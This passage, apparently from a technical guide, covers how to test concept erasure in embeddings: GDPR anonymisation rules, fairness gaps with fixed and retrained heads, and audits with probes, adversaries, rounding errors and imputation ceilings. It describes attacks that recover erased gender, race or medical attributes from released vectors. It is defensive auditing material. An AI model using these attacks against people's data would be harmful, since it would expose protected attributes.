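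Parts of this law may change. The European Commission proposed amending the GDPR based on its own reading of the SRB ruling. *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2026) reports that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, rejected that approach in February 2026 after a negative opinion from the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor. The Council's negotiating position from October 2026 keeps the current definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). That position is not yet law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027 (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026).

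The EDPB's anonymisation guidelines are a draft that was open for public comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The final version will replace a 2014 opinion, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The Board tells regulators to consult that same 2014 opinion in its opinion on AI models. The ICO still tells organisations to use the motivated-intruder test, but its guidance is under review because of the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

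### Should the test always use the strongest adversary?

One could skip most of the seven questions and always test against the strongest reader available. This fits the view of Akbari and colleagues that erasure should protect against every adversary. It also helps that evaluators wouldn't need to know who the readers will be, which they often don't. Files get copied, recipients hire people with new skills, and someone can try a new attack on old vectors years after their release. The EDPB draft describes a contextual approach, in which the assessor considers what each recipient can do, and acknowledges that an assessor who doesn't know about one recipient's capabilities may wrongly conclude that the data are anonymous.

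But stricter erasure usually reduces utility, sometimes as a matter of arithmetic. Suppose again that 80% of patients with tubes and 20% of those without have pneumothorax, and that the two groups are the same size. If an embedding is completely independent of tube status, any diagnosis based on it must flag the same share of both groups. The error rate in each group is at least the gap between that share and the group's true rate of pneumothorax. The two gaps add up to at least 60 percentage points, so the average error rate is at least 30%, however good the images are. An embedding that hides only the information about tubes that the diagnosis doesn't already reveal could, in principle, allow perfect accuracy.

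Testing against the strongest adversary may also set a stricter standard than the task requires. A firm that wants its scoring model to ignore gender may not need to stop a neural network from finding gender in vectors that stay inside the firm. In an interpretability experiment, if very strict erasure also damages a lot of unrelated information, a drop in the network's performance no longer shows that the network was using the concept.

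Nobody can test against every possible reader. Akbari and colleagues search only smooth functions because, with a finite sample, a sufficiently complicated function can appear to find a relationship between two independent variables. Even a reader with unlimited computation can lack side information, such as the task label.

The EDPB draft suggests a sensible way to combine the two positions. The assessor can start with a simplified test, ignoring the differences between recipients and checking whether an attack is possible at all. If it isn't, the data are safe to treat as anonymous. If it is, the assessor can then consider whether any relevant recipient is reasonably likely to carry it out. The Board adds that failing the simplified test does not prove that data are personal, so outsiders cannot use a failure to show that an organisation broke the law.

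Erasure tests can follow the same order. The evaluator first attacks with the broadest reader that is practical to train, giving it the task label. If the attack succeeds, the evaluator then checks whether anyone in the written threat model could do the same, with a margin for better attacks in the future. The margin can be small for an in-house model, because the firm can repeat the test whenever it changes the classifier, but a published file needs a much larger one. Some of that margin is easy to add. For example, He and colleagues give their attacker every patient's true diagnosis, even if the release would leave it out, so that their test does not underestimate what a better-informed recipient could learn.

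## When the erased vectors feed a task classifier

A task classifier's decisions may still depend on the erased concept, even if the classifier wasn't trained to predict it. Suppose a lender erases gender from its applicants' vectors. The last part of its model, the head, computes a score from each erased vector, and the lender approves everyone who scores above a cut-off. The right test of whether approvals still depend on gender depends on whether the lender keeps the head's old weights or retrains the head on the erased vectors.

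### Testing a head with fixed weights

If the weights stay fixed, the evaluator doesn't have to guess what the reader will do with the vector. They can run the head and look at its decisions:

1. Fit the eraser on the fitting data, then freeze the eraser, the head's weights and the cut-off.
2. Run the head on held-out examples, once with the original vectors and once with the erased ones. Include any other inputs the head will receive in use.
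3. For each group, record the average score, the selection rate (the share of the group that the head approves) and the true-positive rate (the share that it approves among people who would repay).
4. Compare the gaps between groups before and after erasure, and the head's accuracy as well.

It also helps to test a random eraser that removes the same number of dimensions, as Neeraj and Sarkar did for their particle classifier. Any edit to the vectors can change a fixed head's decisions, so a change may have little to do with the concept.

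For a linear head and a binary concept, the LEACE formula tells us in advance how each score will change. If w is the head's weight vector and d is again the difference between the group means, then

change in score = −(wᵀd) × [dᵀS⁺(x − m)] / [dᵀS⁺d]

The factor wᵀd is the gap between the groups' average scores before erasure. If a head already gives both groups the same average score, LEACE doesn't change any of its scores, no matter how much its decisions differ between the groups. The head a + az in the coin example is one such head.

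Even when LEACE changes the scores, it only equalises the groups' averages. Suppose the lender has two equally large groups of applicants, and 80% of group A and 20% of group B would repay. The first of the representation's two coordinates is 1 for people who would repay and 0 for everyone else, and the second records the group. The head's score is the first coordinate. LEACE makes the second coordinate constant, lowers the first by 0.3 for everyone in group A and raises it by 0.3 for everyone in group B.

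| Applicant | Share of the group | Score before erasure | Score after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, would repay | 80% | 1 | 0.7 |
| Group A, would default | 20% | 0 | −0.3 |
| Group B, would repay | 20% | 1 | 1.3 |
| Group B, would default | 80% | 0 | 0.3 |

The average score is now 0.5 in both groups. With a cut-off of 0.5, erasure doesn't change any decisions. The lender still approves everyone who would repay and nobody else, which means 80% of group A and 20% of group B. With a cut-off of 0.75, the lender made these same decisions before erasure, but afterwards it refuses everyone in group A and still approves everyone in group B who would repay. The gap in true-positive rates goes from zero to 100 percentage points.

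Equal averages would be enough if the lender used the score directly, for example by lowering the interest rate by a fixed amount per point. Both groups would then pay the same average rate. With a cut-off, the share of each group that passes also depends on how its scores are spread around the average.

Probing for the concept doesn't show whether the lender's cut-off is harmless or harmful. On these erased vectors, a linear probe trained with logistic loss performs at chance, while a nonlinear probe identifies every applicant's group because the four types of applicant have four different scores. Changing the cut-off changes neither result, since neither probe uses the head's weights or its cut-off.

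Erasure can also make the task harder. In the example, it moved the people in group A who would repay (0.7) closer to the people in group B who would default (0.3), and with noisier scores the two would overlap. According to He et al., pairs like these explain why LEACE makes linear diagnosis from X-rays worse.

Whether approval rates of 80% and 20% are acceptable depends on the fairness standard. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups, while equal opportunity requires equal true-positive rates. If the groups differ in the share of people who would repay, a perfectly accurate head satisfies equal opportunity but not demographic parity. Before running the test, the evaluator therefore has to decide which gap would count as a failure.

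### The true-positive-rate gap in occupation prediction

Many papers on erasure and fairness use Bias in Bios, a dataset of short biographies from the web, with each person's gender and profession. It dates from 2019, and Ravfogel and colleagues used it in 2020 to test INLP. They had 393,423 biographies covering 28 professions and kept 98,344 of them for testing. For a profession y, the true-positive-rate gap is

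gap(y) = P(predicted y | woman whose profession is y) − P(predicted y | man whose profession is y)

For example, if a classifier recognises 70% of male surgeons and 55% of female surgeons, the gap for surgeons is −0.15. The researchers combined the 28 gaps into a single figure, the root mean square (RMS), which is the square root of the average squared gap. They also correlated the gap in each profession with the share of women in it. Before erasure the correlation was close to 0.9, so the classifier tended to favour women in professions with many women and men in professions with few.

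They tested three representations: word counts, summed FastText word vectors, and a vector from BERT's final layer.

| Representation | Accuracy, before → after INLP | RMS gap, before → after | Correlation with share of women, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 78.2% → 80.1% | 0.203 → 0.124 | 0.894 → 0.670 |
| FastText | 78.1% → 73.0% | 0.184 → 0.089 | 0.896 → 0.425 |
| BERT | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 | 0.883 → 0.470 |

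With BERT, the gap fell by about half, and accuracy fell by 5.7 percentage points. INLP had to remove 300 directions, one for each gender classifier, to achieve this. Deleting names and pronouns from the biographies was less effective, since an earlier study that did this with word vectors still found a correlation of 0.71.

Two details of the method affect what these figures mean. First, Ravfogel and colleagues trained INLP's gender classifier in each round on biographies from one randomly chosen profession. They did this because guarding gender overall does not guard it within a profession, and the true-positive-rate gap compares people within the same profession. An eraser fitted on all professions at once might do worse on this measure.

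The other is whether they retrained the head. Their general procedure includes retraining, but their description of the biography experiment doesn't explicitly mention it, so the table is not good evidence about a head with fixed weights.

In a smaller experiment on tweets, they did state that they retrained the head. The task was to predict whether a tweet was happy or sad, and the concept to erase was whether it was written in African American English or Standard American English. When the dialects were equally common among happy and sad tweets, INLP reduced the gap only from 0.19 to 0.16, and accuracy fell from 76% to 75%. When 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad ones were in African American English, the gap fell from 0.45 to 0.15, but accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. In that condition, dialect alone predicts the sentiment of 80% of tweets, so part of the original accuracy may have come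 from relying on dialect, which erasure was supposed to prevent.

Small samples inflate the RMS gap. Suppose a classifier recognises 80% of both men and women in every profession, and each profession has 100 test biographies of men and 100 of women. The true gap is zero, but each measured gap has a standard error of about 0.057. Squaring stops positive and negative errors from cancelling, so the RMS gap will also be about 0.057 on average. An evaluator should report how many people each gap is based on, especially for rare professions.

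These results are six years old, and erasers have changed since. In 2023, *LEACE* applied its formula to the same problem of gender bias in BERT's vectors and removed one direction, whereas INLP had removed hundreds. More recent work examines how much the choice of eraser matters once someone retrains the head.

### Retraining can make different erasers equivalent

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) compares linear erasers that delete the same directions but put different things in their place. It also introduces one such eraser, SPLINCE, which keeps linear guardedness and preserves the covariance between the vector and the task label. SPLINCE preserves this covariance because deleting the concept's directions tends to remove task information too when the task and the concept are correlated.

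A vector (x₁, x₂) with mean zero, whose group means differ only in x₁, shows how these erasers differ. Each has to discard x₁ but can replace it with any multiple of x₂. SAL, an older method, projects orthogonally, which replaces x₁ with zero. LEACE replaces x₁ with its best linear estimate from x₂, which we can assume is x₂ itself. SPLINCE uses the multiple that preserves x₁'s covariance with the task label, which is 3x₂ if that covariance was originally three times that of x₂.

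| Eraser | Erased vector | Score from a fixed head that adds the coordinates | Share of people scoring above 2 | Smallest sum of squared weights that gives the score x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAL | (0, x₂) | x₂ | 2% | 1 |
| LEACE | (x₂, x₂) | 2x₂ | 16% | 1/2 |
| SPLINCE | (3x₂, x₂) | 4x₂ | 31% | 1/10 |

All three vectors linearly guard the concept, because x₂ has the same mean in both groups. But the same fixed head selects 2% of people after one eraser and 31% after another, if x₂ follows a standard normal distribution.

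If the lender retrains the head, all three erasers lead to identical predictions. With any of them, a linear head can only produce a multiple of x₂ plus a constant, and the best such score is the same in each case.

This holds in any number of dimensions. Let A and B be two projections that delete the same directions. The difference between x and Bx lies in those directions, so A maps it to zero and Ax = A(Bx). In the same way, Bx = B(Ax). Each erased vector is a linear function of the other, so every linear head for one has a linear head for the other that gives the same scores. If the training loss depends only on the scores and has a single best solution, retraining gives the same predictions for both.

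For a binary concept, LEACE and the mean projection of Haghighatkhah and colleagues delete the same direction, so they tie under these conditions. INLP usually deletes more directions, so the result doesn't cover a comparison between INLP and LEACE.

A penalty on large weights breaks the tie, because the loss then depends on the weights as well as the scores. As the last column of the table shows, a head needs ten times as large a sum of squared weights to produce the score x₂ after SAL as after SPLINCE. The same penalty so discourages the use of x₂ much more strongly after SAL. Software for logistic regression often applies such a penalty by default, so anyone comparing erasers with a retrained head should report the penalty's strength.

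### How much the choice of eraser mattered in practice

Holstege and colleagues tested the fixed-head case on language models, where retraining the output layer usually takes too much compute. They applied the erasers to the last layer of three Llama models and left the output layer unchanged. The models completed prompts such as "the plumber wanted that", and the researchers compared the probabilities of "he" and "she". Each profession had a stereotype score, which is high for "plumber" and low for "nurse", and a factual score, which is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". They aimed to remove the influence of the stereotype and keep that of the facts.

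A regression then estimated how much each score affected the models' choice of pronoun. Each figure below is the factor that multiplies the odds of "he" over "she" when a score rises by one, so 1 means no effect.

| Model | Factor | No erasure | SAL | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | Factual | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
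| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 13B | Factual | 20.2 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | Factual | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

All three erasers did about equally well on stereotypes, though they overshot slightly. Their factors fell below 1, which means that a more male stereotype now makes "he" a little less likely. For factual gender, the factors with SPLINCE were four to seven times those with SAL. But SPLINCE still changed how the models used factual gender, raising the factor by more than half in both Llama 2 models and lowering it by almost a third in Llama 3 8B, so preserving a covariance in the vectors doesn't guarantee that a fixed head will behave as it did before.

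Another fixed-head test used WinoBias, a set of sentences in which the model must identify which of two workers a pronoun refers to. In two of the three models, SPLINCE improved accuracy more than the other erasers, particularly where the right answer went against the stereotype.

Holstege and colleagues tested the case where the classifier is retrained after erasure. They fine-tuned BERT to tell professors' biographies from others and erased gender. They also fine-tuned a multilingual model to detect toxic comments and erased the language (English, German or French). They then refitted a logistic regression on the erased vectors, with a penalty on squared weights tuned on validation data. They varied how strongly the task label was associated with the concept in the training data, and tested on data with no such association. As the association grew stronger, SPLINCE increasingly outperformed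 SAL and LEACE, both in overall accuracy and in accuracy on the combination of task label and concept where accuracy was lowest.

This result depends on the penalty, since the theorem predicts a tie without it. The averages cover only three training runs for the biographies and five for the comments. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of when preserving the covariance helps. They add that SPLINCE can change the vectors a lot and sometimes fails in a network's middle layers.

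### Whether the decisions can reveal the concept

Ravfogel and colleagues argued when they introduced INLP in 2020 that if the vectors linearly guard gender and the last layer is linear, the classifier's decisions cannot take gender into account. Ravfogel and a partly different group of colleagues later examined this argument in their work on log-linear guardedness. They asked how well an observer could predict the concept after seeing only the classifier's decision for each person, not the vector.

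For a head that makes yes-or-no decisions, they proved that the observer learns almost nothing about the concept if no linear threshold rule on the vector predicts it better than a constant guess. The observer can guess that everyone with a yes belongs to group A and everyone else to group B, guess the reverse, or ignore the decision. Because the head says yes when a linear score is above a cut-off, the first two strategies are themselves linear threshold rules on the vector, so under this condition they can't beat a constant guess either.

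The condition is that the vectors must guard the concept against threshold rules. In the theorem, the predictors are "discretized": they give the value they favour a fixed probability δ, such as 90%, and the other value 1 − δ. Because their confidence never varies, their average loss depends only on how often they are right. For δ above one half, the V-information works out as

log(δ / (1 − δ)) × (accuracy of the best linear rule − share of the most common value)

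So the theorem requires that no linear rule be noticeably more accurate than always guessing the most common value. Equal group means do not ensure this, as the 75% rule in the coin example showed. Therefore, someone who has applied LEACE can't rely on the theorem without separate evidence about accuracy.

The paper's other guarantee is the bound on selection rates from the coin example. If the two groups are the same size and no linear rule predicts the group with accuracy more than ε above 50%, the selection rates of any linear yes-or-no head differ by at most 2ε. (The paper's bound is 4ε because it adds the differences for "yes" and "no".) The bound holds even if men greatly outnumber women in one profession, as long as the dataset as a whole is balanced.

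Without that balance, the bound can fail badly. Suppose one group makes up 10% of applicants, and a head approves half of that group but only 10% of everyone else. An observer who guesses that approved applicants belong to the smaller group and rejected applicants to the larger one is right 86% of the time, compared with 90% for always guessing the larger group. If the vector contained only this decision, it would pass the accuracy test despite a 40-point gap in selection rates.

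### Heads with more than two classes

The argument breaks down when the head chooses among more than two classes, as the four-class head in the coin example did. Ravfogel and colleagues showed how to build such a revealing head more generally:

1. Draw several flat boundaries through the space of vectors, so that they divide it into regions. Suppose that everyone in a given region has the same value of the concept, although different regions may have different values.
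2. Make one class for each region. Its weight vector is the sum of the directions perpendicular to the boundaries, each with a plus or minus sign according to which side of that boundary the region is on.
3. Compare the score of a person's own region with that of any other region. Boundaries that have both regions on the same side contribute nothing to the difference, and every boundary between them adds a positive amount. The person's own region therefore has the highest score.
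4. Look up the concept value of the predicted region.

Multiplying all the weights by a large number also pushes the head's probability for the right region close to 1. The construction works however well the vectors guard the concept against a linear probe, but it depends on the assumption in the first step. It proves that a revealing head exists in such cases, but it doesn't prove that training a head to predict professions would produce one.

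Their experiments measured both possibilities for yes-or-no heads. They took BERT vectors for Bias in Bios, reduced them to 256 dimensions and erased gender with R-LACE. Linear classifiers then trained to detect gender scored less than 2% above the accuracy of always guessing the majority gender. For 15 pairs of professions, such as physician and nurse, they trained a head to tell the two apart and then tried to predict gender from its decisions. They also trained heads solely to reveal gender, each together with a second classifier. These heads revealed some gender information on held-out data, but less than the original vectors contained. The profession heads revealed much less.

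The reported results with more classes cover only the purpose-built heads. These heads had between 2 and 64 classes, and 4 to 8 were enough to recover gender almost perfectly. The classes no longer stood for professions, because training could group people in whatever way best revealed gender. A linear layer, a choice among classes and another linear layer form a small neural network, so the experiment is closer to an attacker training a nonlinear probe than to a firm retraining its own classifier.

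A firm with a multiclass head can check it directly by tabulating the predicted classes against the concept, such as gender, on held-out people and measuring how well the predicted class identifies it. The firm should then do the same with the true classes, because if most nurses in the data are women, even a perfect profession classifier's predictions carry information about gender. If the predicted classes identify gender better than the true ones do, the head's mistakes depend on gender. If they identify it about equally well, the mistakes may still depend on gender, because random mistakes can hide the effect, so the firm should also compare the true-positive rates of men and women in each class.

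## When someone trains a new classifier for the concept

Anyone with the erased vectors and some examples labelled with the concept can train a new classifier to predict it. The simplest version of this attack uses a linear classifier. Its result depends heavily on how the evaluator trains the classifier and whose data they use.

### Why an old probe is almost no test

Training a new classifier takes more work than reusing a probe trained before the erasure, but some erasers automatically pass a test that uses the old probe. INLP, for example, deletes exactly the component that its latest probe used, so that probe then gives every input the same score.

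Suppose two equally common groups have mean vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Within each group, the two coordinates are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The best linear probe gives the less noisy first coordinate four times the weight of the second and identifies the group 86.8% of the time. If we delete the direction of its weights, (4, 1), this probe's accuracy drops to 50%. But the group means differ along (1, 1), so part of the difference remains, and a new probe is right 64.5% of the time. Deleting (1, 1) instead would make the means equal and leave a new probe at 50%.

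Much more of the concept can survive in real embeddings. In their work on R-LACE, Ravfogel and colleagues deleted one INLP direction from BERT's vectors for biographies, and a new gender classifier's accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 99.3%. Haghighatkhah and colleagues attribute this to the support vector machine (SVM) that INLP often uses. An SVM looks for the widest gap between two groups. If the groups are separable, its direction depends only on the examples at the edges of that gap, so deleting the direction can leave most of the other examples separated.

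An old probe is still worth running as a first attack because it takes little compute, and it is the right test when that same probe is what will be applied to the representation in practice.

### Gender in word vectors

In early work on removing gender from word vectors, developers measured the bias their methods left by how far a word's vector still pointed along a fixed gender direction. Hard-Debiased (2016) and GN-GloVe (2018) were both tested this way. Hard-Debiased computed a gender direction from ten pairs of words such as "he" and "she", then set every neutral word's component along it to zero. GN-GloVe trained new vectors with most of the gender information concentrated in the last coordinate, which users could then drop.

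Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether the rest of the vector still revealed gender. They left out words with an explicit gender, such as "mother", and labelled the others by their original position between "she" and "he". "Petite" and "sassy" were near one end, "rookie" and "burly" near the other. They then ran two tests:

- They took the 500 most extreme words at each end and had k-means, an algorithm that uses no labels, sort all 1,000 into two clusters.
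- They took the 5,000 most extreme words, trained a new classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the remaining 4,000.

| Vectors | Clusters that match gender, before → after | New classifier's accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-Debiased | 99.9% → 92.5% | 98.3% → 88.9% |
| GN-GloVe | 100% → 85.6% | 98.7% → 96.5% |

For GN-GloVe, "before" means ordinary vectors trained on the same text. The explanation is that debiasing hardly changed which words were close to each other. "Nurse" no longer leaned towards "she", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

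The clustering result shows that a linear classifier can recover gender from Hard-Debiased, at least for the 1,000 words. With two clusters, k-means assigns each word to the closer of two centres, so the boundary between the clusters is flat. This linear rule recovered gender for 92.5% of the words, and k-means used no gender labels to find it. The trained classifier's accuracy isn't evidence that a linear one would succeed, because it was a nonlinear SVM.

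Ravfogel and colleagues later retrained linear classifiers when they tested INLP on another set of word vectors. A new linear SVM scored 80.7% after they deleted ten hand-picked gender directions, and 54.4% after they deleted ten directions found by INLP. After 35 rounds of INLP, a linear SVM scored 49.3%, but a small neural network still scored 85.0%.

All these words came from the extremes of the original gender direction, where gender is easiest to predict. The percentages would probably be lower for a random sample of the vocabulary.

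### A fresh attacker against a trained adversary

Researchers can also try to remove a concept while they train a network. In adversarial training, an encoder turns each text into a vector. One classifier predicts the task label from that vector, and a second classifier, the adversary, predicts the concept. Training adjusts the encoder to lower the task classifier's loss and raise the adversary's. Even if the adversary ends up doing no better than chance, a new classifier trained on the vectors may still be able to predict the concept.

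Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, checked this with tweets. The task was to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. The concepts were the author's race, gender and age, each with two equally common values. As a proxy for race, they used whether the tweet was in African American or Standard American English. After adversarial training, they froze the encoder and trained a fresh attacker on its vectors. This attacker had the same architecture as the adversary, and they trained and tested it on the same tweets.

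In every case the adversary's own accuracy was within four points of 50%. The fresh attacker did better:

| Task and concept | Fresh attacker, ordinary encoder | Fresh attacker, adversarially trained encoder | Share of the advantage over chance that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 41% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 61% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 84% |
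| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 78% |

The last column shows why a test needs a reference from unerased vectors. The attacker predicted gender with 60.1% accuracy before erasure and 58.5% after, a drop of only 1.6 points. Without the first figure, the second would suggest that erasure had left only a small leak.

Elazar and Goldberg tested whether the encoder had removed the concept only from its training examples. They trained new attackers on 90% of those examples and tested them on the other 10%, where they scored between 58.1% and 64.3%. So information about the concept remained even in the data used to remove it. A more likely explanation is that the adversary never had time to adapt to an encoder that changed at every step, whereas the new attackers trained on fixed vectors.

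Stronger adversaries helped only a little. Using five adversaries at once reduced the new classifier's accuracy at predicting race in the sentiment task from 56.0% to 54.8%. With ten, the network could no longer learn the task.

Ravfogel and colleagues later found a far larger gap when they fine-tuned BERT to predict professions from the biographies while an adversary tried to predict gender. The adversary's accuracy ended up close to chance. New classifiers then predicted gender with 98.0% accuracy when BERT had been trained against a small neural network, and 99.4% when the adversary was linear. Always guessing the majority gender would have scored 53.5%.

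### The attacker's data

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) asked in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* whether the fresh attacker had found anything general about gender and age. The original gender and age data came from only 436 Twitter users, with up to 1,000 tweets each. If the same person's tweets are in both the training and test data, an attacker can score well by recognising that person's habits.

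They repeated the experiment with a test set of authors who were not in the training data. They also applied the trained attackers to text from other sources:

| Test data | Age, ordinary encoder | Age, adversarial | Gender, ordinary encoder | Gender, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New authors, same collection | 67.9% | 53.5% | 56.8% | 53.7% |
| Tweets by 100 other authors | – | – | 50.9% | 52.6% |
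| A third Twitter collection | – | – | 51.6% | 50.7% |
| Blogs | 50.6% | 55.1% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 49.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3% | 50.2% | 50.3% | 48.3% |

The attackers still did significantly better than chance on new authors from the same collection, but they mostly failed on text from other sources, even with the ordinary encoder. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the attackers had learned correlations specific to one sample, and that these correlations would not bias the network's decisions on new text.

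That conclusion is too reassuring for someone who plans to release vectors. All the attackers trained on the original tweets, so the experiment does not show how well a new attacker would do if someone trained it on labelled blogs. The results in the lower rows apply to someone whose labels come only from another source. In the hospital example, a participating site's training data would come from the same source as its targets.

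The reply also left out race, where the original leak was largest in absolute terms. Elazar and Goldberg had tested one of their race attackers on 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, and it was 59.7% accurate, higher than on the original test set.

An eraser can also be less effective on a population it was not fitted on. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that INLP assumes a large fitting dataset from the same distribution as the data it will later process. If a hospital fits an eraser on data from adults and then uses it for children, the children's data may encode the concept along directions that the eraser did not remove. An attacker who trains a classifier on labelled data from children could find those directions, even if an attacker who trains on data from adults could not.

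### How to run the retrained linear test

1. Divide the people, not the individual examples, into three sets: one for the eraser, one for the attacker and one for the test. If the threat model includes attackers with data from elsewhere, add a second attacker set from such a source.
2. Fit the eraser on the first set using double-precision arithmetic. Freeze it and apply it to the other two sets.
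3. Train a linear probe on the attacker's erased vectors until its loss stops falling. Give it as many labelled examples as the attacker could plausibly collect, and use part of the attacker's set to choose the strength of any penalty on large weights.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy, loss and AUROC on the test set. Work out the uncertainty from the number of people, since one person's examples tend to resemble each other.
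5. Repeat the last two steps with the original vectors, using the same examples, and report both sets of results.

He and colleagues follow a similar plan. They divide the patients into five groups and use each group once as the test set. They use 80% of the remaining patients for the eraser and the classifiers that predict the diagnosis, and 20% for the attackers. Within each part, they set aside a tenth of the patients for choosing between models.

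People who keep the test data separate can still make the mistake of training the attacker on the data used to fit the eraser. After LEACE, as in the hospital example, the best logistic probe on those data gives everyone the same score, so its AUROC on the test set will also be 0.5, no matter how much information about the concept the test vectors contain. An attacker with its own labelled examples might do much better. Repeating INLP's stopping check on the data used to fit it is equally uninformative.

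A badly fitted probe can also hide a leak, and the R-LACE experiments contain a likely example. With BERT fine-tuned to predict professions, the gender classifier scored 85.4% on the original vectors but 96.3% after Ravfogel and colleagues deleted one INLP direction. Deleting a direction cannot help an optimal classifier, which could have ignored that direction, so the classifier for the original vectors was probably far from optimal. An evaluator who sees a probe improve after erasure should check the probe's training before drawing conclusions about the eraser.

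### What remains on new data after LEACE

*A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure* (Sharma and Khattar, 2026) is mainly about attackers who edit the network before the eraser, but it also includes an audit of LEACE with the network unchanged. Sharma and Khattar used pairs of image classes, such as cats and dogs, and 512-dimensional vectors from the image network ResNet-18. They fitted LEACE in double precision to make rounding errors negligible. Before erasure, linear classifiers scored between 87% and almost 100%, depending on the pair. After erasure, a linear probe scored about 51% on the fitting data but between 58.5% and 59.8% on held-out data.

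This doesn't contradict the theorem behind *LEACE*, which covers only the fitting data. Sharma and Khattar also measured convex loss. No linear predictor they tried beat a constant guess on the fitting data, but some did on held-out data.

Sampling error alone could explain a leak of this size. LEACE deletes the difference between the estimated group means, which is slightly off from the true difference. If we rescale the vectors so that every direction has a variance of 1, the squared distance that remains between the true means of a strongly represented concept is roughly

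k × (1/n₁ + 1/n₀)

where k is the number of dimensions, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of fitting examples in the two groups. For equal groups this is the scaling with dimensions over examples that He and colleagues derive.

In their main experiments, Sharma and Khattar used 4,000 images to fit the eraser and another 4,000 for the attacker. If the audit used the same numbers, the formula gives 512 × (1/2,000 + 1/2,000), or about 0.51, so the means are still about 0.72 standard deviations apart. If the groups are bell-shaped, the best possible linear probe would be right 64% of the time. A probe trained on 4,000 examples would be right about 59% of the time, which is what they found.

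The remedy is more fitting data. With 40,000 images instead of 4,000, the best possible probe would be right only 54.5% of the time.

Rare concepts are harder to erase because the formula depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. Suppose a hospital fits LEACE to 768-dimensional vectors from 800 patients with chest tubes and 10,000 without. The remaining squared distance is about 1.04, so the best linear score could still have an AUROC of about 0.76 on new patients. A real attacker would do worse unless it had a great many labelled patients, which is another reason to record how many it could get.

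### Rounding errors

Computers usually store the numbers in neural networks in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. Double precision keeps about 16. Sharma and Khattar found that the choice of precision can determine whether a concept appears to have been erased. They compared a linear head trained by gradient descent with a ridge solver, which uses a formula to find the weights that minimize squared error plus a penalty on large weights.

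| Precision used to fit the eraser and run the solver | Head trained by gradient descent | Ridge solver |
|---|---|---|
| Single | about 51% | 83% to 96% |
| Double | about 51% | about 51% |
| Three coarser formats | about 51% | about 51% |

In single precision, the solver recovered much of what LEACE was supposed to remove, while the other probe detected none of it. According to Sharma and Khattar, rounding errors in the fit left a tiny but consistent trace of the concept in a direction that should have contained none.

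Suppose a coordinate that was +1 for cats and −1 for dogs should become 0 after erasure, but rounding leaves +0.0000001 for cats and −0.0000001 for dogs. A linear classifier can still separate them perfectly if it multiplies this coordinate by ten million. Gradient descent would take impractically long to reach such a weight, because each step is proportional to the size of the coordinate. A ridge solver can compute the weight directly if its penalty is small enough.

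Double precision removes the trace much more accurately. Coarser formats instead hide it, because their larger rounding errors mask the consistent pattern.

Sharma and Khattar recommend fitting erasers in double precision and auditing them with a closed-form probe, such as the ridge solver. Testing on the fitting data is useful here as a check on the arithmetic. Exact LEACE would keep the solver's score near chance on that data, so a score well above chance indicates a numerical fault.

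They changed the precision of the fit and of the solver together, so their results don't show what happens when someone fits the eraser in double precision and then saves the vectors in single precision. A custodian who does this should run the solver on the saved file, because that is what recipients will have.

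## When an attacker wants the attribute itself

A recipient who wants to know which patients had chest tubes can use more than a linear probe. In He and colleagues' threat model, the attacker knows the tube status of some patients in the release and, without a copy of the eraser, can train any kind of model on their erased vectors to infer the status of the others.

An audit against this attacker has to distinguish between imputation, which infers the attribute from the diagnosis alone, and conditional leakage, which is the additional information about the attribute that the embedding provides. An eraser could prevent only the leakage.

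### The imputation ceiling

The best AUROC for predicting tubes from the diagnosis alone depends only on β = π₁ − π₀, where π₁ is the share of patients with tubes who have pneumothorax and π₀ is the share among patients without tubes. The formula comes from drawing one patient at random from each group and guessing that the one with pneumothorax had the tube.

- The guess is right if only the patient with the tube has pneumothorax, which has probability π₁(1 − π₀).
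- The guess is wrong if only the patient without the tube has it, which has probability (1 − π₁)π₀.
- If both patients have it or neither does, the diagnosis can't separate them, and AUROC counts the pair as half right.

The AUROC is the probability of a right guess plus half the probability of a tie. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, this equals

1/2 + [π₁(1 − π₀) − (1 − π₁)π₀] / 2 = 1/2 + (π₁ − π₀)/2 = 1/2 + β/2

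If β is negative, the attacker reverses its guesses, so the general formula is 1/2 + |β|/2. He and colleagues call this the imputation ceiling.

An attack that scores above the ceiling proves conditional leakage. Without such leakage, patients with the same diagnosis would have the same distribution of embeddings whether or not they had a tube. For guessing tubes, the embedding would then be only a noisy copy of the diagnosis, so no attacker could do better with it than with the diagnosis itself.

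An attack that scores below the ceiling doesn't show whether the representation leaks the attribute, because an attacker without the diagnoses may lose more by not knowing them than it gains from a leak.

### How to run the attack

The audit extends the retrained linear test and keeps its division of people into separate sets for the eraser, the attacker and the test.

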